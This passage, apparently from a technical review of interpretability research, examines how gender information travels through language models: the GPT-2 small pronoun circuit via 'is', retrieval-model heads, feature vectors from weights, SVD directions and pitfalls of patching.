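This is encouraging, but it is weaker evidence of consistency than the paper's subtitle, "Consistent Circuit Discovery", suggests. The main experiments test how well the top-ranked heads account for the model's behaviour by patching in activations from corrupted prompts, so the results again depend on which corrupted prompts are used. They do not compare the rankings from two independent sets of paraphrases. The method also ranks heads without tracing the connections between them. Researchers could not tell from a high rank on the pronoun task whether a head carries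 gender or only helps another head find the name. To distinguish the two, they would still need to patch into the receiving head's values.

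## Which routes have been traced from a gendered word to the output?

Researchers have traced gender information from a gendered word to the output in only a few cases. One route runs through GPT-2 small and ends in an English pronoun. Another, reported in August 2026, runs through models that match search queries with documents and ends in a relevance score. Researchers found both routes using path patching.

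### From "Dave" to "he" in GPT-2 small

Mathwin and Corlouer (2023) traced the pronoun route in *Identifying a Preliminary Circuit for Predicting Gendered Pronouns in GPT-2 Small*, a short, preliminary report from a weekend hackathon. They used ACDC, an algorithm that searches for a circuit by deleting connections. ACDC's creators, Conmy and colleagues, describe the result in an appendix to their own paper.

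The data consisted of 100 prompts such as "So Dave is a really great friend, isn't", which the model should continue with "he". The corrupted version was "That person is a really great friend, isn't". *APP* (2025), a paper on a faster form of path patching, explains that without "So", the corrupted prompt would be one token longer. With it, "Dave" and "person" both come second, and every later word has the same position in both prompts.

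ACDC treated the queries, keys and values of each head as separate nodes, kept the important positions apart and deleted connections at a threshold of 0.05. In the usual labels for heads, 4.3 means head 3 in layer 4, with both counts starting from 0. The circuit that remained works like this:

1. At the name, head 0.4 and MLP 0 process the embedding. Head 0.4 attends to its own position, so it moves nothing and only transforms the name's vector in place, much as an MLP would. MLPs 3 and 5 also matter at this position.
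2. Heads 4.3 and 6.0, active at "is", attend to the name and copy information from it.
3. MLP 7 transforms what has arrived at "is". More connections lead into it than into any other node in the circuit.
4. Heads 9.7 and 10.9, active at the end of "isn't", attend to "is" and write a signal for the correct pronoun. MLPs 10 and 11 have the largest direct effect on the output.

In GPT-2, each layer's attention heads run before its MLP. Head 4.3 can therefore carry what MLP 3 wrote at the name, but only head 6.0 runs late enough to carry what MLP 5 wrote. The two heads may carry different versions of the information, and MLP 7 is the first important MLP that could combine them. Conmy and colleagues report that MLP 7 matters but don't work out what it computes, so the idea that it combines them is a guess.

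MLPs play a larger part here than in the name-choosing circuit that Wang and colleagues found in the same model. One likely reason is that choosing a name only requires repeating a word from the prompt. "He" doesn't occur in the prompt about Dave, so some part of the network has to convert the name into a gender and the gender into a pronoun.

### Why the stop at "is" matters

The word "is" has no gender and is the same in every prompt, but by the time heads 9.7 and 10.9 run, the vector at "is" depends on the name before it, and the heads take the gender information from that vector. A researcher who looked only for attention from the end of the sentence to "Dave" could miss this route. Conmy and colleagues add that saliency maps, which score each input word by how strongly the output responds to it, could not have revealed the role of MLP 7 at "is". They consider this role early evidence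 of what other researchers call the summarization motif, in which a model gathers information about earlier words at a later token.

The route also uses value composition. Heads 4.3 and 6.0 write to the "is" position, and heads 9.7 and 10.9 read the result through their value matrices. Elhage and colleagues had found that value composition contributed very little in their two-layer model.

If the circuit is right, the effect of an intervention should depend heavily on the layer. Replacing the vector at "Sarah" with the one from "Dave" before layer 4 should change the pronoun. Making the same replacement at layer 8, or erasing gender from the name there, should do much less because "is" already holds a copy of the gender information.

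Gender information may pass through "is" because the tag question at the end has to match the main verb. "Isn't" repeats "is", so the last position may attend to "is" whatever the subject's gender, and would then also pick up any gender information stored there. If so, gender information might pass through "is" only in sentences with a tag question. This is speculation, but it would be easy to test with sentences that need a pronoun and have no tag question.

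### How good is the evidence for the circuit?

Mathwin and Corlouer checked the attention patterns of all five heads in ordinary runs of the model. Conmy and colleagues report that head 0.4 attends from the name to itself, heads 4.3 and 6.0 attend to the name, and heads 9.7 and 10.9 attend to "is". These patterns fit the proposed route, but they can't show what information the heads carry. To test this, Mathwin and Corlouer ran path patching on nodes in the middle of the circuit, which gave further evidence that the pathway through "is" matters. The appendix gives no effect sizes for these experiments. MLPs have no attention patterns, so the evidence for the roles assigned to MLPs 3, 5, 10 and 11 is mainly the connections that ACDC kept.

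The circuit performed about 65% as well as the full model while using 5% of the model's combinations of head and position, which leaves a good deal unexplained. The 5% is also less impressive than it sounds, because most words in the sentence probably don't matter to the task and all the combinations at those words drop out automatically. A judge made this point in feedback on Mathwin and Corlouer's entry, calling the figure "a bit inflated".

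The same judge would have preferred corrupted prompts that used a name of the opposite gender, since "That person" removes the name along with the gender. Information from the name reached "is" through a head's values, as expected, but the judge was particularly surprised that it then affected the end of the sentence through the key at "is". A key influences how much attention a position gets, so this part of the route may have little to do with gender.

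Suppose that a head at the final position attends to "is" with a weight of 0.6 whenever the subject is a name, and 0.2 when the subject is "That person". Replacing the key from the "Sarah" prompt with the key from the neutral prompt would then cut the head's contribution from +3 to +1, even though the key contains no gender information. Using the key from a "Dave" prompt instead would leave the weight at 0.6 and the contribution at +3. Patching from neutral prompts can't distinguish a key that carries gender from one that only marks the subject as a name, so some of the circuit's connections may belong to a mechanism for finding names.

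ACDC may have missed other routes, because it can delete one of two redundant inputs, as it did in its creators' toy transformer. If another head carried gender straight from "Dave" to the end of the sentence, and either route was enough on its own, the search could have removed the direct one. The circuit is evidence that GPT-2 small moves gender information through "is", but much weaker evidence that it uses no other route.

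The details of this circuit are now only of historical interest, because GPT-2 small is tiny by current standards and the head numbers don't apply to other models. The circuit is still useful as a worked example of a model storing gender information at a word that has no gender itself, which gives researchers a reason to check the positions between the cue and the target.

### From a gendered word to a search score

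Chen, de Rijke and Eickhoff (2026), in *A Mechanistic Analysis of Gender Sensitivity in Dense Retrieval Models*, traced gender to a relevance score rather than a predicted pronoun. A dense retrieval model encodes a search query and a document as separate vectors, and the dot product of the two is the document's relevance score. A gendered word in the document can change this score even for queries such as "how to become CEO", where gender should make no difference.

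Their data came from Grep-BiasIR, a collection of 118 gender-neutral queries. Each query has one relevant and one irrelevant document, and each document exists in a male, a female and a neutral version, for 708 texts in all. For the query "career opportunities nurse", one document recommends nursing as a career for "Women", "Men" or "You". The researchers adjusted the texts so that the tokens lined up. They replaced "moms", which the tokeniser splits in two, with "mothers", and changed "hair loss" to "adult hair loss" to match "male hair loss". They also filtered out proper names used as gendered terms, so the cues are mostly words like "women" and "males", whereas Mathwin and Corlouer used only names.

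All five models are encoders, like BERT. They differ in how they make one vector out of many:

- Two versions of DistilBERT, a smaller relative of BERT, and a model called MiniLM use the final vector of a special marker at the start of the text.
- A third DistilBERT and a BERT model average the final vectors of all tokens.

This difference determines whether gender information has to move between positions. If a model keeps only the vector at the start marker, attention must carry the information there, or it is lost. Averaging the vectors includes the one at "women", so the information can stay where it is.

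Chen and colleagues first used activation patching. At each layer, they replaced either the residual stream or the output of all the attention heads together, one position at a time. Only patching the gendered words or the start marker had an effect. In the DistilBERT shown for the start-marker design, the gendered words mattered less in later layers while the start marker mattered more, and the marker's effect appeared only when they patched attention. Both results would be expected if attention moved gender information from the words to the marker. In the DistilBERT that averages, the gendered words stayed about equally important through all the layers, and patching attention did almost nothing.

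The researchers also found an effect at the gendered words before the first layer, and concluded that the signal originates in the input embeddings. That is correct, but the design makes this result nearly inevitable. The versions of a document differ only in the gendered terms and occasional adjustments, so before any attention has taken place, the difference can only be at those words.

### Working backwards through the value vectors

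To find the heads involved, the researchers worked backward through the model. They first patched each head's output along the path to the residual stream after the last layer, just before the model forms its single vector, and kept the heads whose effect was at least two standard deviations from the average. They then patched the outputs of earlier heads into the value vectors of those heads to see which earlier heads supplied the information that the later ones pass on.

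In the six-layer DistilBERT models, the search led to two heads in the last layer, 5.3 and 5.11, and from there back to heads 4.1, 4.5 and 4.10, which had weaker effects. In the twelve-layer BERT, it led from heads 11.3 and 11.11 back to head 10.6. In MiniLM, more heads were involved, each with a smaller effect.

The agreement between models is slightly less impressive than it looks, because three of the five are DistilBERTs, and DistilBERT was initialised with half of BERT's layers. Heads 3 and 11 may matter in the last layer of both designs because DistilBERT inherited them from BERT. MiniLM is more independent, and it fits the pattern least well.

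The size of each effect needs some care as well. The researchers always moved activations from the higher-scoring version of a document into the lower-scoring one, and measured

$$\text{effect} = \frac{s_{\text{patched}} - s_{\text{low}}}{\sqrt{1 + (s_{\text{high}} - s_{\text{low}})^2}}$$

where $s$ is the relevance score. The 1 under the root keeps pairs with almost equal scores from dominating the average. It also means that an effect of 0.08 is not a recovery of 8%. If the two scores differ by 0.2, a patch that closes the whole gap has an effect of only 0.20, so 0.08 would be about 40% of the gap. If they differ by 1, closing the gap gives 0.71, and 0.08 would be about 11%. The effects are useful for ranking heads within one comparison, but they don't add up to an account of the whole score difference.

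As a further test, the researchers replaced the output of each identified head with its average over all documents and positions. This reduced the score differences, most of all between male and female versions, but the gendered-neutral pairs with the largest differences hardly changed. In many of these pairs, the neutral word also appeared in the query, as "partner" does in "when is a partner too tall?". Replacing "partner" with a gendered word in the document changes the gender and also removes a match with the query. When the researchers excluded such documents, the effect was more uniform.

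The heads therefore carry information about matching terms as well as gender, and Chen and colleagues describe them as places where several signals converge rather than a dedicated gender circuit. The example also shows why "That person" is a problem in the GPT-2 study, because a neutral word usually differs from a gendered one in more than gender.

Steering gave more direct evidence that the late heads carry gender. The researchers computed the average difference in activation between male and female versions of the documents, multiplied it by a positive or negative number, and added it to the heads' output. The number's sign determined whether the intervention favoured the female or male versions. At the embeddings, both signs shrank the difference between male and female, which could mean that the intervention was only adding noise there.

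### Do male and female documents take different paths?

In all five models, gendered documents tended to score lower than neutral ones, and female documents lower than male ones. Many documents scored about the same in every version. The score changes from neutral to male and from neutral to female were strongly correlated (0.83 to 0.89), so the two gendered wordings usually had similar effects on a document's score.

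The main heads that write to the final layer were the same whether the researchers compared male with female, male with neutral or female with neutral, and only the sizes of the effects differed. The links from earlier heads into the values of later ones were less consistent. This table gives the strongest such link in each model, with a dash where the effect fell below the cut-off of two standard deviations.

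| Model | Link | Male and female | Male and neutral | Female and neutral |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DistilBERT, start marker (TAS-B) | 4.1 to 5.3 | 0.08 | 0.03 | 0.04 |
| DistilBERT, start marker (multi-qa) | 4.1 to 5.3 | 0.07 | 0.03 | 0.04 |
| MiniLM, start marker | 4.3 to 5.11 | 0.05 | 0.02 | 0.04 |
| DistilBERT, average | 4.1 to 5.11 | – | 0.03 | – |
| BERT, average | 10.6 to 11.3 | 0.04 | – | – |

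The female versions tend to score further from the neutral ones, so there is more of a difference to transmit, and the measure tends to increase with that difference. The last two columns are therefore not evidence of a separate female route. A dash means that the head did not stand out from the rest, not that its value was zero.

The direction of patching limits the comparison further. The researchers always patched from the higher score to the lower one, so some patches put male activations into a female document, others did the reverse, and the averages mix the two. This suited their question of how sensitive the models are to gender in either direction, but it can't show whether "men" and "women" depend on different heads. At most, the results support the claim that the models use largely the same late heads for both kinds of word.

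### Direct or relayed?

In GPT-2 small, the gender information moves twice, from the name to "is" and from "is" to the end. The retrieval models that use a start marker also have two heads in sequence, with a head in one layer feeding the values of a head in the next. But it isn't clear whether the information passes through a position between the gendered word and the marker. Chen and colleagues patched heads at all positions at once, so the result would look the same whether head 4.1 writes at the gendered word, at the start marker or at a word in between.

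Their activation patching did separate the positions, and ordinary words had no visible effect. This is evidence against a relay but does not rule one out, because they averaged the effect over all the ordinary words in a document. If one word in fifty were a relay with an effect of 0.5 and the rest had none, the average would be only 0.01. Mathwin and Corlouer could find the stop at "is" because their graph represented that word's position separately.

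The models that average have less need for a relay and may not have to move gender information at all. Path patching still found heads in their last layer that alter the score. These heads may spread some gender information to other positions or rework it at the gendered word. Again, patching every position at once can't distinguish these two possibilities.

The studies also give quite different impressions of the MLPs, partly because their methods differ. ACDC searched for MLPs and heads together and found MLPs at every stage. Chen and colleagues concentrated on attention because it had the largest effects in their early tests, but they acknowledge preliminary signs that MLPs play a role. Like Wang and colleagues, they let the MLPs recompute during path patching, so the link from head 4.1 to head 5.3 includes whatever the MLPs do in between. Their results don't establish how much the MLPs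 contribute.

### Would the route hold for other sentences and models?

A model could well use the same heads for two pronoun templates that require the same lookup. Merullo, Eickhoff and Pavlick (2023), in *Circuit Component Reuse Across Tasks in Transformer Language Models*, reproduced Wang's name-choosing circuit, with small differences, in GPT-2 Medium, a larger model. They then examined a task in which the model reads a list of coloured objects and has to give the colour of one. About 78% of the most important heads (25 of 32) were the same in the two tasks, although the sentences look nothing alike. Both tasks require copying a word chosen from the prompt. By contrast, the known circuit for continuing "The war lasted from 1517 to 15" has almost nothing in common with the name-choosing one.

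Simple templates tend to give simple circuits. *Identifying a Circuit for Verb Conjugation in GPT‑2* (2025) covers a related agreement task in GPT-2 small, where the model should follow "Alice" with "walks" and "Alice and Bob" with "walk". On the basic template, a small fraction of the model's components and positions was enough for nearly normal performance, but more complex sentences required substantially more. Mathwin and Corlouer's 100 pronoun prompts all have the same simple structure, so their circuit may be the smallest version of a larger one.

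The best evidence on newer models comes from Veloso and Schütze, who tested Llama-3.1-8b and Olmo-7b on many prompts such as "Mary is nice, isn't". For each type of prompt, they looked for the smallest circuit that recovered at least 80% of the model's behaviour, then tested it on the other types. In Llama, circuits for stating a gender, as in "Mary identifies as", recovered on average 77.2% of the behaviour on prompts of that kind and 72.9% on prompts that call for a pronoun, so they remained mostly effective when the task changed. Circuits found with nouns such as "sister" as cues transferred best and those found with names transferred worst, which suggests that a route found only with names may not generalize well. Veloso and Schütze suspect that the greater variety of the nouns produces a more general circuit.

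The two models differed in how they distributed the connections shared by all the tasks between heads and MLPs. The circuits don't identify token positions, so they can't show whether gender information passes through "is" on its way to the output in "Mary is nice, isn't".

A prompt set from *Beyond Patching* would suit a more demanding test. It has 18 templates, such as "After the long meeting, Ronald said that", and the corrupted version replaces the name with one of the opposite gender, in this case "Amy". The hackathon judge wanted this comparison. The example has no "is" and no tag question, so if GPT-2 small also relays the gender through an intermediate word here, it must use a different one, perhaps "said".

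Other work on pronouns has looked mainly at which components matter. *Observable Propagation* (2023) applied path patching to a model with more layers than GPT-2 small and found three heads (13.11, 15.13 and 17.14) that were very important for both subject and object pronouns, all in layers that GPT-2 small lacks. The overlap suggests that a model can use the same late heads for "she" and "her".

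Gender information cannot always be relayed through an intermediate position. *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (2026) traces how a model continues "The princess lost" with "her", to which it gives a probability of 0.586. "Lost" comes directly after "princess", and attention carries information only forwards, so no position in between could relay the gender. Even so, the two strongest contributions to "her" come from separate pathways. The traced graph has 150 parts, each a small piece of the model's weights. With only these parts active, the probability of "her" rises to 1.000. When the researchers masked the other parts in the way that did the most damage, it fell to 0.443, which they take as a sign that the graph still misses some of the computation.

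## What do the value and output matrices write about gender?

Patching can show that head 10.9 of GPT-2 small matters for the choice of "she", but not what information the head picks up from the vectors it attends to. A patch from "Dave" to "Sarah" would affect both a head that responds to anything feminine and one that responds only to women's names. Observable propagation (Dunefsky and Cohan, 2024) uses the model's weights to work out which direction in the residual stream a head reads when it shifts the model towards "she" or "he".

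### From a pronoun back to the direction a head reads

The logit difference is a linear function of the logits. Let $n$ be a column vector with one entry for each token in the vocabulary: +1 for "she", −1 for "he" and 0 for everything else. Multiplying the logits by $n$ gives "she" minus "he". Dunefsky and Cohan call a function of this kind an observable. Leaving normalisation aside for the moment, and writing $W_U$ for the unembedding matrix, a head at the target position $i$ adds the following directly to the logit difference:

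$$\sum_j A_{ij}\,x_j W_V W_O W_U\, n = \sum_j A_{ij}\,(x_j\, y), \qquad y = W_V W_O W_U\, n$$

Everything to the right of $x_j$ is fixed by the weights, so a researcher can multiply it out without running the model. The result is a vector $y$ with the same dimension as the residual stream. The dot product of $y$ with the vector at "Sarah", multiplied by the attention weight, is the amount that "Sarah" adds to "she" minus "he" through this head. Dunefsky and Cohan call $y$ a feature vector.

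An invented residual stream with three coordinates shows how this works. Earlier layers write the gender of a name into the first coordinate. The unembedding uses the second, adding 1 to "she" and subtracting 1 from "he" for each unit. The third marks a token as a name and raises both pronouns by 1 per unit. The head copies the first coordinate into the second at half strength, and the third onto itself at full strength:

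$$W_V W_O = \begin{pmatrix} 0 & 0.5 & 0\\ 0 & 0 & 0\\ 0 & 0 & 1 \end{pmatrix}, \qquad W_U\, n = \begin{pmatrix} 0\\ 2\\ 0 \end{pmatrix}, \qquad y = \begin{pmatrix} 1\\ 0\\ 0 \end{pmatrix}$$

Suppose the vector at "Sarah" is (3, 1, 2) and the head attends to it with a weight of 0.5. The dot product with $y$ is 3, so the head adds 1.5 to the "she" logit minus the "he" logit. Computing the head's output in full gives the same answer, since the head writes (0, 0.75, 1), which raises "she" by 1.75 and "he" by 0.25. With "Dave" at (−3, −1, 2), the head adds −1.5. The second coordinate at "Sarah" has no effect because this head's output doesn't depend on it, even though the unembedding uses that coordinate for gender. The name marker doesn't affect the difference either, because it raises both pronouns equally.

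For a relay through two heads, $y$ is the product of the first head's OV matrix, the second head's OV matrix and $W_U n$, in that order. Longer chains work the same way. MLPs are nonlinear, so the method replaces each one on the path with its gradient at a single point. As in EAP, the gradient is misleading where the output has levelled off. Dunefsky and Cohan therefore take one masculine and one feminine input and use the point between them where the MLP's contribution to the logit difference crosses zero.

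### Does layer normalisation change the direction?

In many models, the rescaling before each layer and the unembedding is layer normalisation, which subtracts the mean of a vector's entries and divides the result by its length. The division is not linear. Dunefsky and Cohan worked out what this does to a feature vector. If $P$ is the matrix that subtracts the mean, the gradient of $y \cdot \text{LayerNorm}(x)$ is

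$$\frac{1}{\|Px\|}\,P\left(I - \frac{(Px)(Px)^\top}{\|Px\|^2}\right) y$$

In words, $y$ loses its component along the input and its component along the all-ones vector, and the factor in front rescales what remains. In a space of $d$ dimensions, a random direction has on average only $1/d$ of its squared length along any given vector, so losing two such components hardly turns it. Their theorem says that for a normally distributed $y$ and $d \ge 8$, the expected angle between the vectors before and after is less than

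$$2\arccos\sqrt{1 - \frac{1}{d-1}}$$

For the 2,048 dimensions of the model they studied, this comes to 0.0442 radians, or about 2.5 degrees. (The paper gives the width as 512 at this point, but its figure matches 2,048.)

A gender direction is not random, though. If $y$ had a cosine similarity of 0.6 with the input, removing its component along the input would turn it by 37 degrees. The theorem is therefore less reassuring than the measurement for the pronoun path, where the vectors computed with and without normalisation had a cosine similarity of 0.998, an angle of 3.8 degrees, after several normalisations in a row.

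All of this concerns direction only. The gradient is inversely proportional to the length of the input vector, so the same gender component has half the effect in a vector twice as long.

### Pronoun directions in GPT-Neo

Dunefsky and Cohan applied the method to GPT-Neo-1.3B, an openly available model with 24 layers of 16 heads. They used two observables, "she" minus "he" and "her" minus "him", and computed a feature vector for every head. With no knowledge of the inputs, a longer feature vector should mean a larger effect, so they compared the lengths with the effects that path patching measured on pairs of male and female prompts. These are the four heads with the longest vectors:

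| Head | Length, "she"/"he" | Patching effect | Length, "her"/"him" | Patching effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 18.11 | 237.3 | outside the top four | 157.0 | outside the top four |
| 17.14 | 236.2 | 5.00 | 159.2 | 2.95 |
| 13.11 | 186.4 | 3.05 | 145.0 | 1.89 |
| 15.13 | 145.4 | 1.20 | 112.3 | 1.86 |

Analyzing only the weights identified the same three heads as path patching, even though this method needs almost no data. It also identified head 18.11, which has a very long vector but little effect. Dunefsky and Cohan suspect the effect is small because the head's query and key matrices may not direct its attention to the name.

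For each of these heads, the "she"/"he" vector and the "her"/"him" vector point almost the same way, with cosine similarities between 0.935 and 0.988. To turn this into a prediction, Dunefsky and Cohan define the coupling coefficient

$$C(y_1, y_2) = \frac{y_1 \cdot y_2}{\|y_1\|^2}$$

If an input has a dot product of $k$ with $y_1$ and is otherwise random, its expected dot product with $y_2$ is $kC$. For head 17.14, $C$ is 0.71, so a token whose dot product with the head's "she"/"he" vector is 10 should have a dot product of about 7.1 with the other vector. On roughly a million tokens of ordinary text, the best-fitting slope for this head was 0.77. For head 15.13, the predicted and measured slopes were both 0.80. For head 13.11, the predicted slope was 0.75 and the measured slope was 0.76.

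So each head reads nearly the same direction for subject and object pronouns, but that direction may not represent gender. A head whose OV matrix has one dominant input direction would give nearly parallel vectors for almost any two observables. Computing the same head's vector for an unrelated pair, such as "cat" minus "dog", would be a useful control.

The vectors also predict the model's output. One path runs from the name through heads 6.6, 9.1 and 13.11. On 600 prompts, made from three templates and 200 names, the dot product of this path's vector with the vector at the name explained about 94.5% of the variance in the model's score for "she" minus its score for "he". A regression needed 60 labelled prompts to do as well.

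Any direction that separates men's names from women's would score high on this measure. The logit difference averaged −5.1 for the male names and +5.0 for the female ones. If the values within each group had a standard deviation of 1.5 (an invented number), a variable that recorded only "male" or "female" would alone account for 92% of the variance. The 94.5% shows that the vector sorts names by gender in the way the model does, but many other vectors might too.

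### Splitting a head into singular directions

Observable propagation starts from a chosen pair of words, so it returns one direction per head and says nothing about the head's other work. Singular value decomposition (SVD) breaks up the whole OV matrix:

$$W_V W_O = \sum_k \sigma_k\, u_k v_k^\top$$

Each term reads the input along one direction, $u_k$, scales the result by the singular value $\sigma_k$, and writes it along another, $v_k$. The read directions are perpendicular to one another, and so are the write directions. The invented head above has two terms. The stronger one (σ = 1) copies the name marker, and the weaker one (σ = 0.5) carries gender. Substituting the sum into the formula for $y$ shows how the two methods fit together:

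$$y = \sum_k \sigma_k\,(v_k^\top W_U\, n)\,u_k$$

The feature vector is a weighted sum of everything the head reads. Each weight is determined by how strongly the corresponding output favours "she" over "he".

In *Beyond Components*, Ahmad, Joshi and Modi (2025) applied SVD to the attention and MLP matrices of GPT-2 small. They gave every singular direction a mask between 0 and 1, froze the model's weights, and trained the masks to keep the output probabilities close to the original while pushing as many masks as possible towards 0. In the OV and MLP matrices, a direction with a mask of 0 takes its activation from a corrupted prompt rather than being removed.

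On prompts such as "So David is a really great friend, isn't", 96.8% of the masks ended up below the cut-off of 0.01. The model was right 75% of the time with the masks in place, compared with 77% for the full model. Some of the surviving OV directions write recognisable pronouns. In this table, the activation is the average amount of the read direction $u_k$ in the head's input. The last column multiplies σ by the difference in activation between masculine and feminine prompts, which shows how much of the direction's output depends on gender.

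| Head and direction | Tokens it favours | σ | Activation, masculine | Activation, feminine | Output that depends on gender |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 9.7, first | their, they | 9.23 | −0.33 | −0.17 | 1.5 |
| 9.7, second | his, he | 8.87 | +0.12 | −0.45 | 5.0 |
| 10.9, first | her, she | 9.15 | −0.27 | +0.65 | 8.5 |
| 10.9, second | her, she | 7.87 | −0.24 | +0.51 | 5.9 |
| 11.8, seventh | his, him | 6.52 | +0.13 | −0.41 | 3.6 |
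| 11.7, first | herself, her | 22.07 | +0.76 | +0.77 | 0.4 |

Heads 9.7 and 10.9 are the two heads at the end of the pronoun circuit that Mathwin and Corlouer found with ACDC. Two quite different methods therefore found the same heads, though in the same model and with the same kind of sentence.

The last row is a warning. The first direction of head 11.7 has by far the largest singular value in the table and writes feminine pronouns, so anyone reading only the weights would take it for the model's main "she" direction. But its activation is practically the same for men and women, and it ended up with a mask of nearly zero. It pushes towards "her" after "David" just as hard as after "Mary". (The near-zero mask doesn't prove that this constant push is useless. The corrupted prompt supplies almost the same activation, so swapping it in changes nothing.)

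### One head, several functions

Head 9.7 has one direction for "their" and another for "his". Its activation on the "their" direction is negative for both David and Mary, which lowers the logits of plural pronouns. Only the "his" direction mainly tracks gender. Elhage and colleagues saw heads copy a similar mixture of gender and plurality. Patching the whole of head 9.7 would replace its activations on both directions at once.

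Ahmad and colleagues examined the query-key matrix of head 9.6, which copies names in Wang's name-choosing task. They found one direction that responds to the first token of the text, one that separates people from actions, and one that picks out names. None of these directions is about gender. GPT-2 small has 65 OV directions in each of its 144 heads (the 65th comes from the biases), or 9,360 in all, so a handful of pronoun directions is a very small share.

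The number of functions researchers find in a head depends partly on their method. In *Interpreting Attention Layer Outputs with Sparse Autoencoders* (2024), researchers examined all 144 heads by hand, using the ten learned features most closely tied to each. They caution that a head with several roles can seem to have just one if that role fills the top ten.

SVD always returns perpendicular directions, whether or not the model's functions are perpendicular, and Ahmad and colleagues concede that they have no formal justification for treating each direction as a function. In head 10.9, for example, the first two directions both write "her" and "she", which looks like one function split in two. The method in *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* also breaks matrices into pieces that each read one direction and write one direction, but it allows more pieces than SVD does, and training chooses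 them by what happens when they are removed. In the attention layers of a small four-layer model, the pieces typically spanned several heads, so while a head may combine several functions, it may also hold only part of one.

### Swapping the gender directions

Ahmad and colleagues tested whether the pronoun directions cause the prediction by replacing each direction's activation with its average from prompts of the opposite gender. They added the change to the last residual stream vector, just before the unembedding, and repeated the test with the change multiplied by 2, 5, 10, 15 and 20. The table gives the logit of the correct pronoun minus that of the opposite one.

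| Directions swapped | Prompts | No swap | Swap | Doubled swap | Difference between the two swaps |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | masculine | 2.53 | −1.10 | −3.82 | 2.72 |
| All | feminine | 2.84 | 1.01 | −1.73 | 2.74 |
| Masculine only | masculine | 2.53 | 0.60 | −0.44 | 1.04 |
| Feminine only | feminine | 2.84 | 2.05 | 0.35 | 1.70 |

The paper emphasises that the swap can completely reverse the model's predictions, which happened only when the swap was amplified. At natural strength, the swap changed 83.5% of the "he" predictions to "she" but only 4.7% of the "she" predictions to "he".

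The averages suggest that something other than the swapped directions favours "she", perhaps a detail of how the code recomputes the logits, so the result need not mean that "she" relies on another route. On average, the swap adds equal and opposite vectors to masculine and feminine prompts, and going from the single to the doubled swap has the same effect on both, about 2.7. Extrapolating back to a swap of size zero should therefore recover the original values, but it gives 1.62 for masculine prompts and 3.75 for feminine ones, a shift of 0.91 towards "she" in each case. The swaps of one gender's directions give almost exactly the same shift. Without it, both kinds of prompt would end up close to zero, with no clear preference for either pronoun.

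On this reading, the gender directions account for about half of the difference between masculine and feminine prompts (2.7 of 5.4 points). The rest presumably comes from components outside the list, such as the late MLPs, which had the largest direct effect in Mathwin and Corlouer's circuit. Because the change enters after the last layer, the test also doesn't measure any effect it would have had through later heads and MLPs.

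The amplified swaps are much weaker evidence. At twenty times natural strength, the change on masculine prompts is 44.8 points, about eight times the gap between real masculine and feminine prompts. Ahmad and colleagues chose directions that write pronouns, and adding enough of any such vector just before the unembedding will flip the pronoun. More generally, a bigger effect does not make a direction a better candidate. In *Whose Effect Is It?*, Tanyel and Ayvaz (2026) prove that, to first order, the effects of patching perpendicular parts of a state add up to the effect of patching all of it. One part can therefore have a larger effect than the whole only if the rest pushes the output in the opposite direction. In one of their cases, a sentiment direction trained to change the answer moved it three times as far as copying the entire state did.

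### From a direction to a mechanism

Dunefsky and Cohan ran a causal test earlier in the network. In prompts with male names, they measured how far the matching female name's vector differed along a feature vector of head 6.6, then added twice that difference at the name's position before layer 6. The average "she" minus "he" rose from −5.14 to +4.88, almost the +5.04 of the female prompts. This is a stronger test than adding a vector at the end because the change could affect all the later layers. However, the results for individual prompts differed from those for their female counterparts by 2.1 on average, and doubling the difference takes the activation beyond what the names produce. They derived the feature vector for occupations rather than pronouns, but the pronoun vector for the corresponding path is nearly parallel to it.

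Even a patch at natural strength can mislead. *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (2023) illustrates this with a network of three units, and the same thing could happen with gender. Suppose units 1 and 3 both hold the gender signal $s$ (+1 for feminine, −1 for masculine) and unit 2 is always 0. The output is unit 3 plus twice unit 2, so it normally equals $s$ and comes entirely from unit 3. Patching the direction (1, 1, 0), scaled to unit length, from a feminine run into a masculine one changes the units from (−1, 0, −1) to (0, 1, −1). The output becomes −1 + 2 = +1, the feminine value. The patch produces this result without changing unit 3, the unit that the network normally uses. It copies the signal from unit 1, which the output ignores, into unit 2, which is normally inactive but does affect the output.

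The paper proposes removing the part of the direction that cannot affect the output, then patching again. In this example, that leaves only unit 2, which is 0 in both runs, so the effect vanishes. An effect that stays about the same after the removal is evidence against the illusion. A feature vector from observable propagation is partly protected from the illusion because, by construction, the head reads every part of it. But when researchers add that vector to the residual stream, every later component also receives it, and some may respond in ways they never would to a real name.

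A model can also write gender information that a later head barely uses. *Weights Read and Write Features* (2026) decomposes the weights of several heads in the name-choosing circuit and finds a component of head 8.6 that promotes female pronouns. Where head 9.6 attends depends on other output from head 8.6, but the important parts of head 9.6's query-key matrix read little from this component.

Finally, a feature vector leaves out the attention weights, which can decide the pronoun when a prompt contains two names. Dunefsky and Cohan argue that the OV matrices are still the place to look for the kind of information that separates one token from another, which is fair for a prompt with one name. But suppose the invented head from the beginning attends to both "Sarah" and "Dave", with dot products of +3 and −3. With attention weights of 0.5 on "Sarah" and 0.1 on "Dave", it adds 1.5 − 0.3 =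 +1.2 and favours "she". If the two weights are swapped, it adds −1.2 and favours "he", even though the vector $y$ is the same.

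## When several words reveal gender, which one supplies it?

The prompts used to study the GPT-2 pronoun circuit contain a single gender cue, but ordinary text often has several. A biography may give an actor's first name, call him an "actor" and refer to him as "he" twice before the next "his". Any one of these words is enough to determine the pronoun, so a correct prediction doesn't show which one the model used. Amirzadeh and colleagues studied this in BERT and GPT-2 using Wikipedia biographies, in which all the cues agree. Other researchers have since used texts about two people with different pronouns, so that the cues conflict.

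### Biographies in which every cue agrees

The biographies contained between two and six cues, with 287 test texts for each number of cues. The first two cues were always the person's first and last names. The rest came from a list of pronouns and gendered nouns such as "actor" and "niece". The target was the last pronoun in the text. BERT predicted it from the words on both sides, and GPT-2 from the words before it. Amirzadeh and colleagues tested both models as released and after fine-tuning, which is extra training on choosing this pronoun. Fine-tuning raised BERT's accuracy from 86.6% to 97.8% and GPT-2's from 66.7% to 77.9%. The analysis covers only the texts that a model got right.

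The researchers used value zeroing on one token at a time in each layer to see which cues shape the vector at the target position. In BERT, the earliest cues had the most influence from the middle layers onwards. The original BERT drew mainly on the first two cues, and the fine-tuned one mainly on the first. In GPT-2, the later cues had more influence and the first cue had the least. The influence of the later cues started in the early layers and peaked near the last layer. These patterns persisted when the researchers deleted the last name and replaced the first name with "he" or "she", so BERT's preference for the first cue does not depend on that cue being a name. Raw attention weights showed no clear pattern in either model.

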